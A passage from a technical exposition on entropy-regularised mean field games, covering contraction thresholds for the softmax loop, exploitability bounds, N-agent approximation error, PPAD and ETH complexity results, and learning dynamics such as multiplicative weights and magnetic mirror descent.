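| 1 | 0.354 | 0.269 | 0.182 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.572 | 0.684 | 0.830 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.464 | 0.352 | 0.161 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.518 | 0.621 | 0.845 | 1 |

At $\tau=0.4$ the swings grow until the share alternates between 0.145 and 0.855. A little entropy shrinks the cycle but does not stop it. Just above the threshold, convergence is slow. Reducing the error by a factor of a thousand takes about 10 rounds at $\tau=1$, 38 at $\tau=0.6$ and 350 at $\tau=0.51$.

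The contraction theorem gives the exact threshold for this game. Moving a share of agents from one side to the other changes the mean field by twice that share in $\ell_1$ distance but changes each action value by just that share, so $K_Q=1/2$. The policy at the first step is also the next distribution, so $K_\Psi=1$. With two actions and plain entropy, the threshold is therefore $1/2$.

Cui and Koeppl report a threshold of 1 and observe convergence from about 0.7, but these figures belong to a different version of the game. In their experiments, crowding on the right costs twice as much as crowding on the left, so going right is worth $-2(1-p)$. This doubles $K_Q$ and raises the theorem's threshold to 1. The map becomes

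$$p\;\mapsto\;\frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl((3p-2)/\tau\bigr)},$$

whose steepest slope is $3/(4\tau)$, so it contracts above $\tau=0.75$. At the fixed point itself the slope is slightly smaller, and the loop converges above about 0.73. At exactly 0.7 the formula still gives a cycle, so the reported value seems to be rounded.

The theorem overestimates here because it allows both action values to move by the larger amount in opposite directions. Only their difference matters, because adding a constant to all values leaves the softmax unchanged. The paper on average-reward games uses this fact to sharpen the softmax bound. It measures a change in values by its span, the largest entry minus the smallest, and shows that the policy changes by at most $1/(2\tau)$ times the span. In the game with unequal penalties, this bound gives a threshold of 0.75, exactly where the map becomes a contraction.

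In rock–paper–scissors the gap is much wider:

| Game | Threshold in the theorem | Threshold from the span | Loop converges above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left–right, equal penalties | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left–right, double penalty on the right | 1 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Rock–paper–scissors | 13.5 | 3.25 | about 1.7 |

The last figure for rock–paper–scissors applies to starting points near the regularised equilibrium. The game's rewards lie between $-3$ and 6, so at the theorem's threshold temperature of 13.5, agents would choose almost at random. Using the formula to set the temperature would add far more randomness than the game requires. A practical alternative is to lower the temperature until the loop stops settling, but this gives no guarantee in advance.

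### What a contraction rules out

A contraction has only one fixed point, so a temperature above the threshold also leaves only one regularised equilibrium. This is a serious drawback in games where agents need to coordinate. Cui and Koeppl mention a herd of hunting animals that must agree on one of several hunting grounds, each of which can be an equilibrium.

In the version of the left–right game where agents gain from joining the majority, the loop converges at every temperature, but a temperature high enough for the contraction theorem removes the equilibria in which the agents coordinate. The map has the same slope at one half as before but with the opposite sign, $+1/(2\tau)$. Above $\tau=1/2$, the fair coin is the only regularised equilibrium, and the herd splits evenly between the two grounds. At $\tau=0.4$ there are two more equilibria, at $p=0.145$ and $p=0.855$, and the loop converges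 to the one on the side where the majority started.

A better proof could lower many of these thresholds, but probably not to zero in every game. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* recounts a proof by Yardim and colleagues that computing approximate equilibria of mean field games is PPAD-complete without structural assumptions such as contraction or monotonicity. PPAD is a class of fixed-point problems that includes finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game. If the regularised loop converged quickly at every low temperature in every game, it could be used to solve every problem in PPAD quickly.

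### Longer games and discounted rewards

In the games above, agents make one decision that matters, so $K_\Psi=1$. In longer games both constants can grow. Suppose transitions do not depend on the population and each reward changes by at most $C$ per unit of change in the population's distribution. An action value adds up at most $T$ rewards that depend on the policy, where $T$ is the horizon, so $K_Q$ is at most $CT$. A change in the policy can add a further shift of its own size to the distribution at each step, so $K_\Psi$ is at most $T$. The sufficient temperature $K_QK_\Psi$ is then at most $CT^2$, and a game ten times as long may need a hundred times the temperature for this guarantee. Guan and colleagues study the same kind of game with a penalty for departing from a reference policy, and according to the average-reward paper, the temperature in Guan and colleagues' condition also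 grows with the horizon.

Transitions that depend on the population can make the constants much larger. In Cui and Koeppl's 50-step epidemic game, infected agents recover with probability 0.3, and a susceptible agent who goes out becomes infected with probability 0.81 times the infected share. When few agents are infected and everyone goes out, a small difference in the infected share grows by a factor of $0.7+0.81=1.51$ per step. Over all 50 steps, this worst case compounds to a factor of about 900 million, so a $K_\Psi$ calculated this way is too large to help choose a temperature.

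Yet the loop converges in this game at $\tau=0.07$ with Boltzmann policies, while the exact best-response loop does not. In the solution, agents keep their distance at first because many are infected. Infections then fall to a level at which distancing and going out are equally good, and near the end agents stop distancing because too little time is left for an infection to do much harm. As Cui and Koeppl lower the temperature further, the loop takes longer to converge and eventually cycles, as in the left–right game.

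Other games have no final step. In a stationary game, the policy and the population's distribution stay constant over time, and in equilibrium the policy reproduces that distribution. With a discount factor $\beta<1$ per step, a change of $c$ in every reward changes an action value by at most $c(1+\beta+\beta^2+\dots)=c/(1-\beta)$. The factor $1/(1-\beta)$ takes the place of the horizon, and is 10 for $\beta=0.9$ and 100 for $\beta=0.99$.

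Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi proved a contraction theorem for discounted stationary games. They allow any strongly convex regulariser, such as entropy, and again require the regularisation to be strong relative to the Lipschitz constants of the game. According to the average-reward paper, their general bound on how strongly the policy reacts contains a factor of $\sqrt{|A|}$, which the softmax bound avoids. With 100 actions, the softmax bound is ten times smaller at the same strength of regularisation.

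### Long-run average rewards

Some agents, such as users who repeatedly connect to a network, care about their average reward over an unlimited time. No horizon or discount factor then limits how much a change in the population can affect action values. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* uses a minorization condition instead. Whatever the agent's state and action, and whatever the population does, the agent's next state is drawn with probability at least $\varepsilon$ from one fixed distribution. The effect of the agent's earlier states therefore fades over time.

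The average-reward criterion determines action values only up to a constant, so it is natural to measure errors in them by their span, the largest value minus the smallest. With probability $\varepsilon$ the next state is drawn from the common distribution, which contributes the same amount to every action value and so does not affect the span. Differences in later values affect earlier ones only through the remaining share $1-\varepsilon$. Each step of the soft Bellman recursion therefore multiplies the span of any error by at most $1-\varepsilon$, at every temperature.

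The outer loop computes the softmax policy for the current distribution $m$ and moves the population one step forward. Two more constants enter here. $K_1$ limits how much an agent's next-state distribution changes with its state, its action and the population, and $L_1$ does the same for the reward. A difference between two distributions changes in one round by a factor of at most

$$1-\varepsilon+K_1+\frac{K_1C_Q}{2\tau},\qquad C_Q=\frac{2L_1}{\varepsilon}\Bigl(1+\frac{K_1}{\varepsilon}\Bigr).$$

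The term $1-\varepsilon$ is the part of the difference that survives because agents start from different states. $K_1$ accounts for the direct effect of the population on transitions, and the last term for the change in the agents' policy. The constant $C_Q$ limits how far the action values move with the population and does not depend on $\tau$. The temperature appears only when the softmax turns values into a policy. The whole factor is below 1 if $K_1<\varepsilon$ and

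$$\tau>\frac{K_1L_1(\varepsilon+K_1)}{\varepsilon^2(\varepsilon-K_1)}.$$

If $K_1$ is half of $\varepsilon$, the threshold is $1.5\,L_1/\varepsilon$, so $1/\varepsilon$ replaces $1/(1-\beta)$. If $K_1\ge\varepsilon$, no temperature satisfies the condition, because entropy dampens only the agents' reaction and the other two terms already add up to at least 1. The loop may still converge in such a game, because the bound adds up worst cases that need not occur together.

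The paper illustrates the theorem with a network whose users choose between a stable, expensive route and a cheap one. Congestion makes every connection less reliable. With $K_1=0.2$, $L_1=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.68$, the threshold is 0.793. At $\tau=2$ the theorem guarantees that the error shrinks by a factor of 0.71 per round, and the loop reaches numerical precision in 20 rounds.

However, this example does not test the entropy term. Congestion lowers the reward and the chance of a good connection equally for both routes and both connection states, so it shifts all action values by the same constant and leaves the users' policy unchanged. With that policy fixed, the model's equations imply that the error is multiplied by about 0.22 each round, which explains the fast convergence. Without the entropy term, everyone would take the cheap route, and the loop would still converge, with a factor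 of 0.25. A test of the theorem's main mechanism would need congestion that affects one route more than the other.

### Several interacting populations

Real systems often contain different kinds of agents, such as cars and lorries on the same roads. Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Variational Contraction Conditions for Iterative Algorithms*, study games with several populations, each with its own costs, transitions, discount factor and regularisation strength. The populations affect one another only through their distributions over states.

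A single Lipschitz constant is too crude for such a game, because one population may react strongly to another that barely reacts back. A matrix keeps track of these effects separately. Suppose that in each round an error in the distribution of cars carries over to the cars with a factor of 0.5 and to the lorries with a factor of 0.1, while an error in the distribution of lorries carries over to the cars with a factor of 2 and to the lorries with a factor of 0.5. The matrix of these factors is

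$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&2\\0.1&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

If only the lorries' distribution is wrong, the error doubles in size when it reaches the cars, so the largest error can grow in the first round. The errors still shrink in the long run if the spectral radius of $M$, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. Here it is $0.5+\sqrt{0.2}\approx0.95$, so the loop converges.

In a game with $N$ populations and finite horizon $T$, the matrix has a row for each population at each time after the start. That makes $N(T-1)$ rows, and the spectral radius generally has no closed formula. Aydın and Başar use generating functions, which encode a sequence of numbers in one function, to reduce the calculation to an optimisation over a single variable. Their condition depends only on the game's Lipschitz constants. With one population, it is equivalent to an earlier condition for that case.

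Aydın and Başar also show when the threshold need not grow with the horizon. With discounted costs, a contraction condition can hold for all horizon lengths at once. The equilibria of the finite-horizon games then converge to the equilibrium of the infinite-horizon game as the horizon grows, and they give rates for this. For a single population, their assumptions are weaker than those of earlier results.

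Aydın and Başar prove that letting some populations adapt faster than others does not relax the contraction condition, as long as the analysis uses only Lipschitz constants. In the example, suppose the lorries settle completely after every change in the cars. An error of 1 in the cars then leaves an error of $0.1/(1-0.5)=0.2$ in the lorries, and the cars' next error is $0.5+2\times0.2=0.9$. The error shrinks somewhat faster per round than before. But if the effect of cars on lorries rises from 0.1 to 0.125, both the spectral radius and this new factor reach 1, so both ways of updating stop being guaranteed to converge at the same point.

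## How close a regularised equilibrium is to a Nash equilibrium

When the temperature is above the contraction threshold, the softmax loop converges to a regularised equilibrium. Its policy is a best response only if the entropy bonus counts as part of the reward, so an agent could still gain by deviating in the original game. A short argument bounds this gain, called the exploitability, in terms of the temperature.

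### A bound on the bias

Let $(\pi,\mu)$ be a regularised equilibrium with plain entropy, in a game where each agent makes $T$ decisions. Write $J(\pi')$ for the expected total reward of an agent that uses $\pi'$ against the fixed mean field $\mu$, and $E(\pi')$ for the expected sum of the entropies at its decisions. Since $\pi$ maximises $J+\tau E$, every policy $\pi'$ satisfies

$$J(\pi')+\tau E(\pi')\;\le\;J(\pi)+\tau E(\pi).$$

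Now let $\pi'$ be an exact best response to $\mu$. Rearranging gives

$$\mathrm{Expl}(\pi)=J(\pi')-J(\pi)\;\le\;\tau\bigl(E(\pi)-E(\pi')\bigr)\;\le\;\tau\,T\log|A|,$$

because each entropy lies between 0 and $\log|A|$. The argument needs no continuity, monotonicity or contraction, so the bound holds at every temperature and for every regularised equilibrium, even if there are several.

With a reference policy $\rho$, the agent pays a penalty for departing from it. The same comparison bounds the exploitability by $\tau$ times the penalty that the exact best response would pay. Choosing an action $a$ with certainty costs $\log(1/\rho(a))$, so

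$$\mathrm{Expl}(\pi)\;\le\;\tau\,T\log\frac{1}{\rho_{\min}},$$

where $\rho_{\min}$ is the smallest probability that $\rho$ gives to any action. For a uniform $\rho$ this is the previous bound. If $\rho$ splits 90 to 10 between two actions, the bound is $2.30\tau$ per decision in the worst case, compared with $0.69\tau$ for plain entropy. But if the best response always takes the 90 per cent action, it is only $0.11\tau$. A reference policy that already favours good actions causes little bias, which is why some algorithms update it as they go.

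The same bounds hold for Boltzmann policies. At each decision, such a policy loses at most $\tau\log|A|$ relative to the best action, assuming optimal play afterwards. The total loss is the expected sum of these one-step losses.

In general, the bound cannot be much smaller. Suppose nothing depends on the population and, at each decision, one action is better than each of the 99 others by $3.6\tau$. The softmax policy then takes a worse action 73 per cent of the time and loses an average of $2.6\tau$ per decision, more than half of the $4.6\tau$ allowed by the bound. These losses add up over the $T$ decisions.

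Cui and Koeppl proved that if rewards and transitions are Lipschitz continuous, then along any sequence of regularised or Boltzmann equilibria whose temperatures go to zero, the policies eventually become $\varepsilon$-equilibria of the $N$-agent game, for any $\varepsilon>0$ and large enough $N$. The theorem gives no rate, so it can't be used to choose a temperature for a target exploitability. The bound above can, at least for the mean field game, where $\tau=\varepsilon/(T\log|A|)$ is always low enough for an exploitability of $\varepsilon$. With two actions and 50 decisions, the bound gives $\tau\approx0.003$ for an exploitability of 0.1.

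### Convergence against closeness

A low temperature brings the regularised equilibrium closer to Nash, but the loop converges only at a high temperature. Both effects appear in the left–right game where the penalty for crowding is twice as large on the right. At its Nash equilibrium, a share $p=2/3$ of the players is on the left.

| $\tau$ | Regularised equilibrium $p$ | Exploitability | Bound $\tau\log 2$ | Softmax loop |
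|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.123 | 0.693 | converges |
| 0.75 | 0.583 | 0.105 | 0.520 | converges |
| 0.6 | 0.592 | 0.091 | 0.416 | cycles |
| 0.1 | 0.647 | 0.021 | 0.069 | cycles |
| 0.01 | 0.664 | 0.002 | 0.007 | cycles |

The equilibria in the last three rows exist, but the loop does not converge to them. At $\tau=0.6$ it alternates between $p=0.245$ and $p=0.892$, where the exploitability is 0.95 and 0.60 respectively. Both are much worse than tossing a fair coin, which has an exploitability of 0.25. When the loop converges, the lowest exploitability it reaches is about 0.10, at $\tau$ just above 0.73.

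In the rock–paper–scissors game with unequal rewards, the uniform policy has an exploitability of 0.33. The loop starts to converge at a temperature of about $\tau=1.7$, where the equilibrium still has an exploitability of 0.26. At $\tau=13.5$, the threshold in Cui and Koeppl's contraction theorem, the exploitability is 0.35, slightly worse than that of the uniform policy. A regularised agent at this temperature slightly favours the actions that earn the most against the current population. When every agent does this, scissors becomes more common and paper rarer. Scissors remains the best reply, but agents still choose it only slightly more often than the other two actions.

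The conflict is sharper in long games. If transitions do not depend on the population and each reward changes by at most $C$ per unit of change in the distribution, a temperature of $CT^2$ is enough for contraction. The bias bound at that temperature is $CT^3\log|A|$. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can have an exploitability above $T$, so the bound is informative only if $CT^2\log|A|<1$. For ten decisions and two actions, $C$ must be below 0.0144, so the population can barely affect rewards.

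These guarantees cover the worst case, and the loop often converges at much lower temperatures than they require. In 2021, Cui and Koeppl ran the loop for 10,000 rounds on the left–right game, rock–paper–scissors and an epidemic game, starting each run from the uniform policy's mean field. They computed all values and mean fields exactly, without sampling, and recorded the exploitability over the last ten rounds. In all three games, the lowest temperature at which the loop still converged gave a lower exploitability than both the exact best-response loop and the uniform policy.

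The epidemic game is the most demanding of the three. It starts with 60 per cent of agents infected and lasts 50 steps. At each step, agents incur a penalty of 1 for being infected and 0.5 for social distancing. With a uniform reference policy, the best mean exploitability was about 0.281. By comparison, the uniform policy itself has an exploitability of a little over 5, calculated from the game's equations, and an agent that always keeps its distance while susceptible incurs a total penalty of about 26. Regularisation therefore gave a useful approximate equilibrium here, while in rock–paper–scissors it improved only slightly on random choice.

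The bias bound is too loose to have guaranteed this success. At $\tau=0.07$, where the loop converges with Boltzmann policies, it guarantees only that exploitability is at most 2.4, and guaranteeing 0.281 in advance would take $\tau\approx0.008$. If the game has small tables of states and actions, a user can compute the exact exploitability afterwards instead of relying on the bound. One backward pass gives the best response to the final mean field, and the exploitability is that response's reward minus the policy's own.

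Cui and Koeppl also note that a loop that has not converged can pass through policies with lower exploitability than the best converged one. It is hard to know in advance when to stop, but if computing exploitability takes little computation, the algorithm can store the best policy so far. They also found that numerical precision limits how low the temperature can go with an entropy term, because $\exp(Q/\tau)$ leaves the range of ordinary floating-point numbers when $\tau$ is small. The algorithm can avoid this problem by subtracting the largest action value from all action values before exponentiating and adding it back after taking the logarithm.

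### From infinitely many agents to $N$

Exploitability in the mean field game assumes infinitely many agents. For a policy with exploitability $\delta$ in that game, Yardim and colleagues bound the exploitability in the $N$-agent game by

$$2\delta+\frac{C_1}{\sqrt N}+\frac{C_2}{N}.$$

The constants depend on the game but not on $N$. With $\delta=\tau T\log|A|$, the regularisation bias adds to the error from replacing the population by its limit. Once the bias is much smaller than that error, lowering the temperature further barely reduces their sum.

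In the left–right game with unequal penalties, the regularisation bias is much larger than the error from the mean field approximation. With a hundred agents, an agent can gain only 0.0033 by deviating from the exact mean field equilibrium. The regularised equilibrium at the lowest temperature where the loop converges has an exploitability of about 0.10, thirty times as much.

The second error can dominate in games with many steps. Let $H$ be the number of steps and $L$ the largest factor by which one step can magnify a difference between two population distributions. For an exact mean field equilibrium, the bound is of order

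$$\frac{H^2}{\sqrt N}\cdot\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}$$

if $L\neq1$, and $H^3/\sqrt N$ if $L=1$. The second formula covers transitions that do not depend on the population. Doubling the horizon then requires 64 times as many agents for the same guarantee. When $L>1$, the required number grows exponentially.

The game that Yardim and colleagues construct for their lower bound shows how this can happen. Agents start on the left or right with equal probability and choose one of two actions, A or B. Each agent then moves to the left or right again, and the side that had more agents tends to get an even larger share. In the mean field limit, the population stays evenly split forever. With $N$ agents, chance creates an initial imbalance of order $1/\sqrt N$, and the transition rule multiplies it by at least five every two steps. With a million agents, the imbalance starts at about 0.1 per cent but is no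 longer small after about nine steps, and soon all agents are on the same side.

While the sides are balanced, both actions give the same reward, and the mean field policy chooses each with equal probability. Once everyone is on one side, A gives a far higher reward than B. An agent that switches to A gains a fixed amount every two steps, so the exploitability grows in proportion to $H$ unless $N$ is at least of order $2^H$. The mean field solution causes this failure, since the $N$-agent game has a simple policy whose exploitability per step shrinks as the game gets longer.

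Even when $L$ is large, the population may behave better than this worst case. In the epidemic game, the worst-case factor $L$ is 1.51, and $L^H/\sqrt N$ falls below 1 only once $N$ reaches about $10^{18}$. But in the middle of the game, about 37 per cent are infected and agents are indifferent between distancing and going out. If they keep to their equilibrium policy at that point, a small random difference in the infected share shrinks to about 0.82 of its size at each step. A simulation with the actual number of agents would be more informative than the bound.

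Stationary games with a discount factor $\beta$ have the same weakness. If no step magnifies differences between population distributions, the error is of order $(1-\beta)^{-3}/\sqrt N$. Without that condition, Yardim and colleagues construct games in which the error is at least of order $N^{-\log_2(1/\beta)}$. At $\beta=0.99$, multiplying the number of agents by ten thousand reduces this lower bound by only an eighth.

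### Why no fast method works for every game

A better algorithm might find regularised equilibria at low temperatures, where the softmax loop cycles, but complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no algorithm can do so efficiently in every game.

The class PPAD consists of the problems that reduce to following a line through a huge directed graph. Each node has at most one predecessor and one successor, and two small circuits compute them. Given one end of a line, the task is to find another end. One must exist, but the line can be exponentially long, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always finds it. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in PPAD and every other problem in PPAD reduces to it. Computer scientists do not use the more familiar theory of NP-completeness here because a solution is guaranteed to exist. Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity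 Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, explains that computing a Nash equilibrium is easier than solving an NP-complete problem, under standard assumptions, because an equilibrium always exists and is easy to check.

Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, proved that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. Finding a strategy profile with exploitability at most $n^{-c}$ is also PPAD-complete for any fixed $c>0$, where $n$ is the number of actions.

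Yardim and colleagues extend this result to mean field games by turning a two-player game into a population. Half of the agents start in a state for player 1 and half in a state for player 2. Each agent chooses one of its player's actions and moves to a state that represents that action. It then receives the action's expected payoff against the actions chosen by the other half. The two halves are in equilibrium exactly when the proportions of agents choosing each action form a Nash equilibrium of the two-player game. Solving this mean field game is PPAD-complete when the required accuracy is part of the input, even though the game has only two steps, its transitions do not depend on the population and its rewards are linear in the population's distribution.

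A second result concerns finding a policy with exploitability at most $\varepsilon/|S|$, where $\varepsilon$ is a fixed constant and $|S|$ is the number of states. With rewards that combine arithmetic with maxima and minima, this problem is PPAD-complete too, again with only two steps. In stationary games, even finding a population distribution that a given policy leaves unchanged is PPAD-complete. An entropy term cannot remove that difficulty, because the policy is already fixed.

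With regularisation above the contraction threshold, the loop needs only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ rounds to come within $\varepsilon$ of the regularised equilibrium. This fast convergence does not contradict these results because, as Yardim and colleagues point out, the bias relative to the Nash equilibrium does not vanish, however long the algorithm runs.

This gap can be large, as in the population version of a two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1 and 1,000 actions per player. A temperature above 1 guarantees contraction, but at $\tau=1$ an agent chooses even the best action with a probability of at most 0.27 per cent. The bias bound guarantees an exploitability of at most 0.1 only when $\tau\le 0.1/\log 1000\approx0.014$, which is about 70 times lower. Finding regularised equilibria at such temperatures is at least as hard as finding approximate Nash equilibria. The entropy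 term therefore makes the problem easy only when it is strong enough to change the game substantially, or when the game has additional structure such as monotonicity.

### Constant accuracy and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In practice, a fixed exploitability such as 0.1 may be enough, even in a large game. Chen and colleagues cite an algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta that finds an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of a two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1 in time $n^{O(\log n/\varepsilon^2)}$. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, this running time grows faster than any polynomial in $n$ but much more slowly than an exponential.

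Aviad Rubinstein proved an almost matching lower bound, which Roughgarden presents. Unlike PPAD-completeness, the bound depends on an additional assumption, called ETH for PPAD, that finding the end of a line takes exponential time. The name refers to the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the hypothesis that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions, each on three variables.

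In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than the number of variables $n$. The PPAD-completeness results are unaffected because they do not assume ETH.

The refutation does affect the assumption behind the lower bound for constant accuracy. *Settling the Complexity of Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2017) defines $n$ in that assumption as the size of the circuits that describe the line. A 3-SAT formula with $O(n)$ variables can express the condition that a node is another end of a line. A $2^{o(n)}$ algorithm for 3-SAT therefore finds such an end in time $2^{o(n)}$, which refutes the simplest form of the assumption, a lower bound of $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c>0$.

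Rubinstein's theorem uses a weaker form of ETH, which allows the exponent to be smaller than $n$ by a power of $\log n$. An algorithm that takes time $2^{n/\log n}$, for example, would refute ETH but not this form, so a bound of $2^{o(n)}$ alone is not enough to tell whether an algorithm refutes the weaker form.

Rubinstein's reduction remains valid in either case. It turns a line problem of size $n$ into a two-player game with about $2^{\sqrt n}$ actions, so a polynomial-time algorithm for finding equilibria to constant accuracy would solve the line problem in roughly $2^{\sqrt n}$ time, much faster than the bound $2^{o(n)}$ guarantees. The refutation gives no faster way to compute equilibria in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more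 than any computer could store.

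## Learning rules with and without entropy, as differential equations and as algorithms

The softmax loop replaces the whole policy in every round and overshoots at low temperatures. An algorithm can instead move the policy part of the way, by an amount that depends on a step size $\eta$. As $\eta$ goes to zero, the algorithm becomes a differential equation in learning time. In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, small steps combined with entropy regularisation guarantee convergence at any positive temperature, but neither guarantees it alone.

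### Matching pennies under four rules

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 show heads. Heads earns player 1 an average of $2y-1$ and player 2 an average of $1-2x$, and tails earns each player the negative of their heads average. The only Nash equilibrium is $x=y=1/2$. The duality gap, the sum of the most each player could gain by deviating alone, is $|2x-1|+|2y-1|$.

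The multiplicative weights rule raises the probability of actions that do well. If $q_t(a)$ is the expected payoff of action $a$ against the opponent's current policy, then

$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\;\propto\;\pi_t(a)\,\exp(\eta\,q_t(a)).$$

In terms of the log-odds $u=\log\frac{x}{1-x}$ and $v=\log\frac{y}{1-y}$, the rule for matching pennies is

$$u_{t+1}=u_t+2\eta(2y_t-1),\qquad v_{t+1}=v_t-2\eta(2x_t-1).$$

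If each step counts as $\eta$ units of learning time, the limit of small steps is the replicator equation, which biologists use as a model of natural selection:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=2x(1-x)(2y-1),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=-2y(1-y)(2x-1).$$

We measure progress by $D$, the sum over both players of the relative entropy of the equilibrium policy with respect to the current policy. In matching pennies, $D=-\tfrac12\log\bigl(16\,x(1-x)\,y(1-y)\bigr)$. The table shows $(x,y)$ starting from $(0.8,0.5)$, where $D=0.223$. The algorithms use $\eta=0.5$, so two steps cover one unit of learning time. The last two rules are defined below.

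| Rule | $t=1$ | $t=2$ | $t=3$ | $t=4$ | $D$ at $t=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential equation | (0.70, 0.26) | (0.43, 0.21) | (0.22, 0.36) | (0.22, 0.64) | 0.223 |
| Multiplicative weights | (0.75, 0.23) | (0.47, 0.12) | (0.16, 0.18) | (0.07, 0.50) | 0.699 |
| Optimistic version | (0.69, 0.23) | (0.35, 0.27) | (0.29, 0.55) | (0.50, 0.66) | 0.051 |
| Entropy term, $\tau=0.5$ | (0.67, 0.31) | (0.47, 0.31) | (0.36, 0.42) | (0.38, 0.55) | 0.033 |

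### Why the differential equation cycles

Under the replicator equation, $\log\pi_i(a)$ grows at a rate equal to the payoff of action $a$ minus player $i$'s average payoff. The relative entropy $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i^*,\pi_i)$ of the equilibrium policy $\pi_i^*$ with respect to $\pi_i$ therefore changes at the rate

$$\sum_a\bigl(\pi_i(a)-\pi_i^*(a)\bigr)\,q_i(a).$$

This is player $i$'s current payoff minus what $\pi_i^*$ would earn against the opponent's current policy. When we add the two players' rates, the current payoffs cancel because the game is zero-sum. The other two terms also cancel if the equilibrium gives every action positive probability, because each equilibrium policy then earns the same amount whatever the opponent does. So $D$ stays constant, and in matching pennies the policies follow a closed curve around the equilibrium. Starting from $(0.8,0.5)$, one lap takes about 7.0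 units of learning time.

With more actions, the path need not close exactly. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that in zero-sum games with such a fully mixed equilibrium, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. Because $D$ is constant, the differences between the accumulated payoffs of a player's actions stay bounded. The dynamics also preserve volume in the space of these differences, because the payoff of a player's action does not depend on that player's own policy. By a theorem of Henri Poincaré, bounded motion that preserves volume returns in this way.

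Their result also covers networks of players who play zero-sum games in pairs. If no equilibrium uses every action, the probabilities of the unused actions go to zero and the policy keeps moving among the remaining actions. The policy converges only if the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium is deterministic.

### Finite steps spiral outward, but averages converge

A finite step increases $D$. The first-order changes cancel as before, which leaves

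$$D_{t+1}-D_t=\sum_i\log\sum_a\pi_i(a)\,e^{\eta(q_i(a)-\bar q_i)}\;\approx\;\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_i\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_i}(q_i),$$

where $\bar q_i$ is player $i$'s average payoff and the variance measures how much its payoff varies across the actions it might choose. The exact expression is never negative, because the exponential is convex. In the first step from $(0.8,0.5)$ the variances are 0 and 0.36, so the approximation predicts an increase of 0.045, and the actual increase is 0.044. A smaller $\eta$ slows the outward spiral without stopping it. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, recount a 2018 proof by Bailey and Piliouras that the policies diverge to the boundary, where some action has probability zero.

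The time average of the policies comes much closer to the equilibrium. Summing the log-odds updates shows that the average of $2y_t-1$ over $T$ steps is exactly $(u_T-u_0)/(2\eta T)$. Along a closed orbit the log-odds stay bounded, so the average approaches the equilibrium at a rate of $1/t$. In the discrete run above, the policy after 16 steps is $(0.95,0.89)$, while the average of the first 16 policies is $(0.43,0.55)$.

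The general argument uses regret, which is how much more a player would have earned per round with the best fixed action in hindsight. With $n$ actions, payoffs between $-1$ and 1 and a uniform starting policy, summing the changes in relative entropy bounds the regret by

$$\frac{\log n}{\eta T}+\frac{\eta}{2},$$

whatever the opponent does. The choice $\eta=\sqrt{2\log n/T}$ makes this $\sqrt{2\log n/T}$. In a zero-sum game, the duality gap of the two average policies equals the sum of the players' regrets, so it also falls like $1/\sqrt T$. In continuous learning time, the bound of Mertikopoulos and colleagues is $\log n/t$ because a differential equation has no finite-step error.

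Counterfactual regret minimisation extends this approach to sequential games with hidden information, such as poker. It runs a separate regret-minimising rule at each decision point, weighting the value of each action by the probability that chance and the opponents' choices lead there. The local regrets together bound the regret of the whole strategy, so in two-player zero-sum games the average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium at a guaranteed rate of $1/\sqrt T$.

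The local rule is usually regret matching, which chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their positive accumulated regrets. If heads has a regret of 3 and tails has 1, the player shows heads 75 per cent of the time. A variant called regret matching$^+$ resets negative totals to zero. Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024) report in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* that counterfactual regret minimisation with this variant performs by far the best in practice on large sequential games. One explanation is that the original rule builds up large negative regrets and then adapts slowly when the opponent changes.

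### Why an entropy term makes the policy converge

Multiplicative weights already involves a relative entropy. The new policy is the one that maximises

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,q_t(a)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t).$$

This penalty only discourages large moves. It vanishes at a fixed point, where $\pi = \pi_t$, so it leaves the game and its equilibria unchanged. Entropy regularisation adds a second penalty, $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)$, for departing from a reference policy $\rho$. The second penalty remains at the fixed point and changes the equilibrium.

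Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria…*, study the rule with both penalties, which they call magnetic mirror descent. With a uniform reference policy it is

$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\;\propto\;\bigl(\pi_t(a)\,e^{\eta q_t(a)}\bigr)^{1/(1+\eta\tau)}.$$

In matching pennies, the rule makes the ordinary update and then divides the log-odds by $1+\eta\tau$, which moves the policy towards playing both actions with equal probability. As $\eta$ goes to infinity, the rule becomes the softmax loop. As $\eta$ goes to zero, it becomes a differential equation in which $\log\pi_i(a)$ changes at the rate $q_i(a)-\tau\log\pi_i(a)$, plus a term that is the same for all actions and keeps the probabilities summing to 1.

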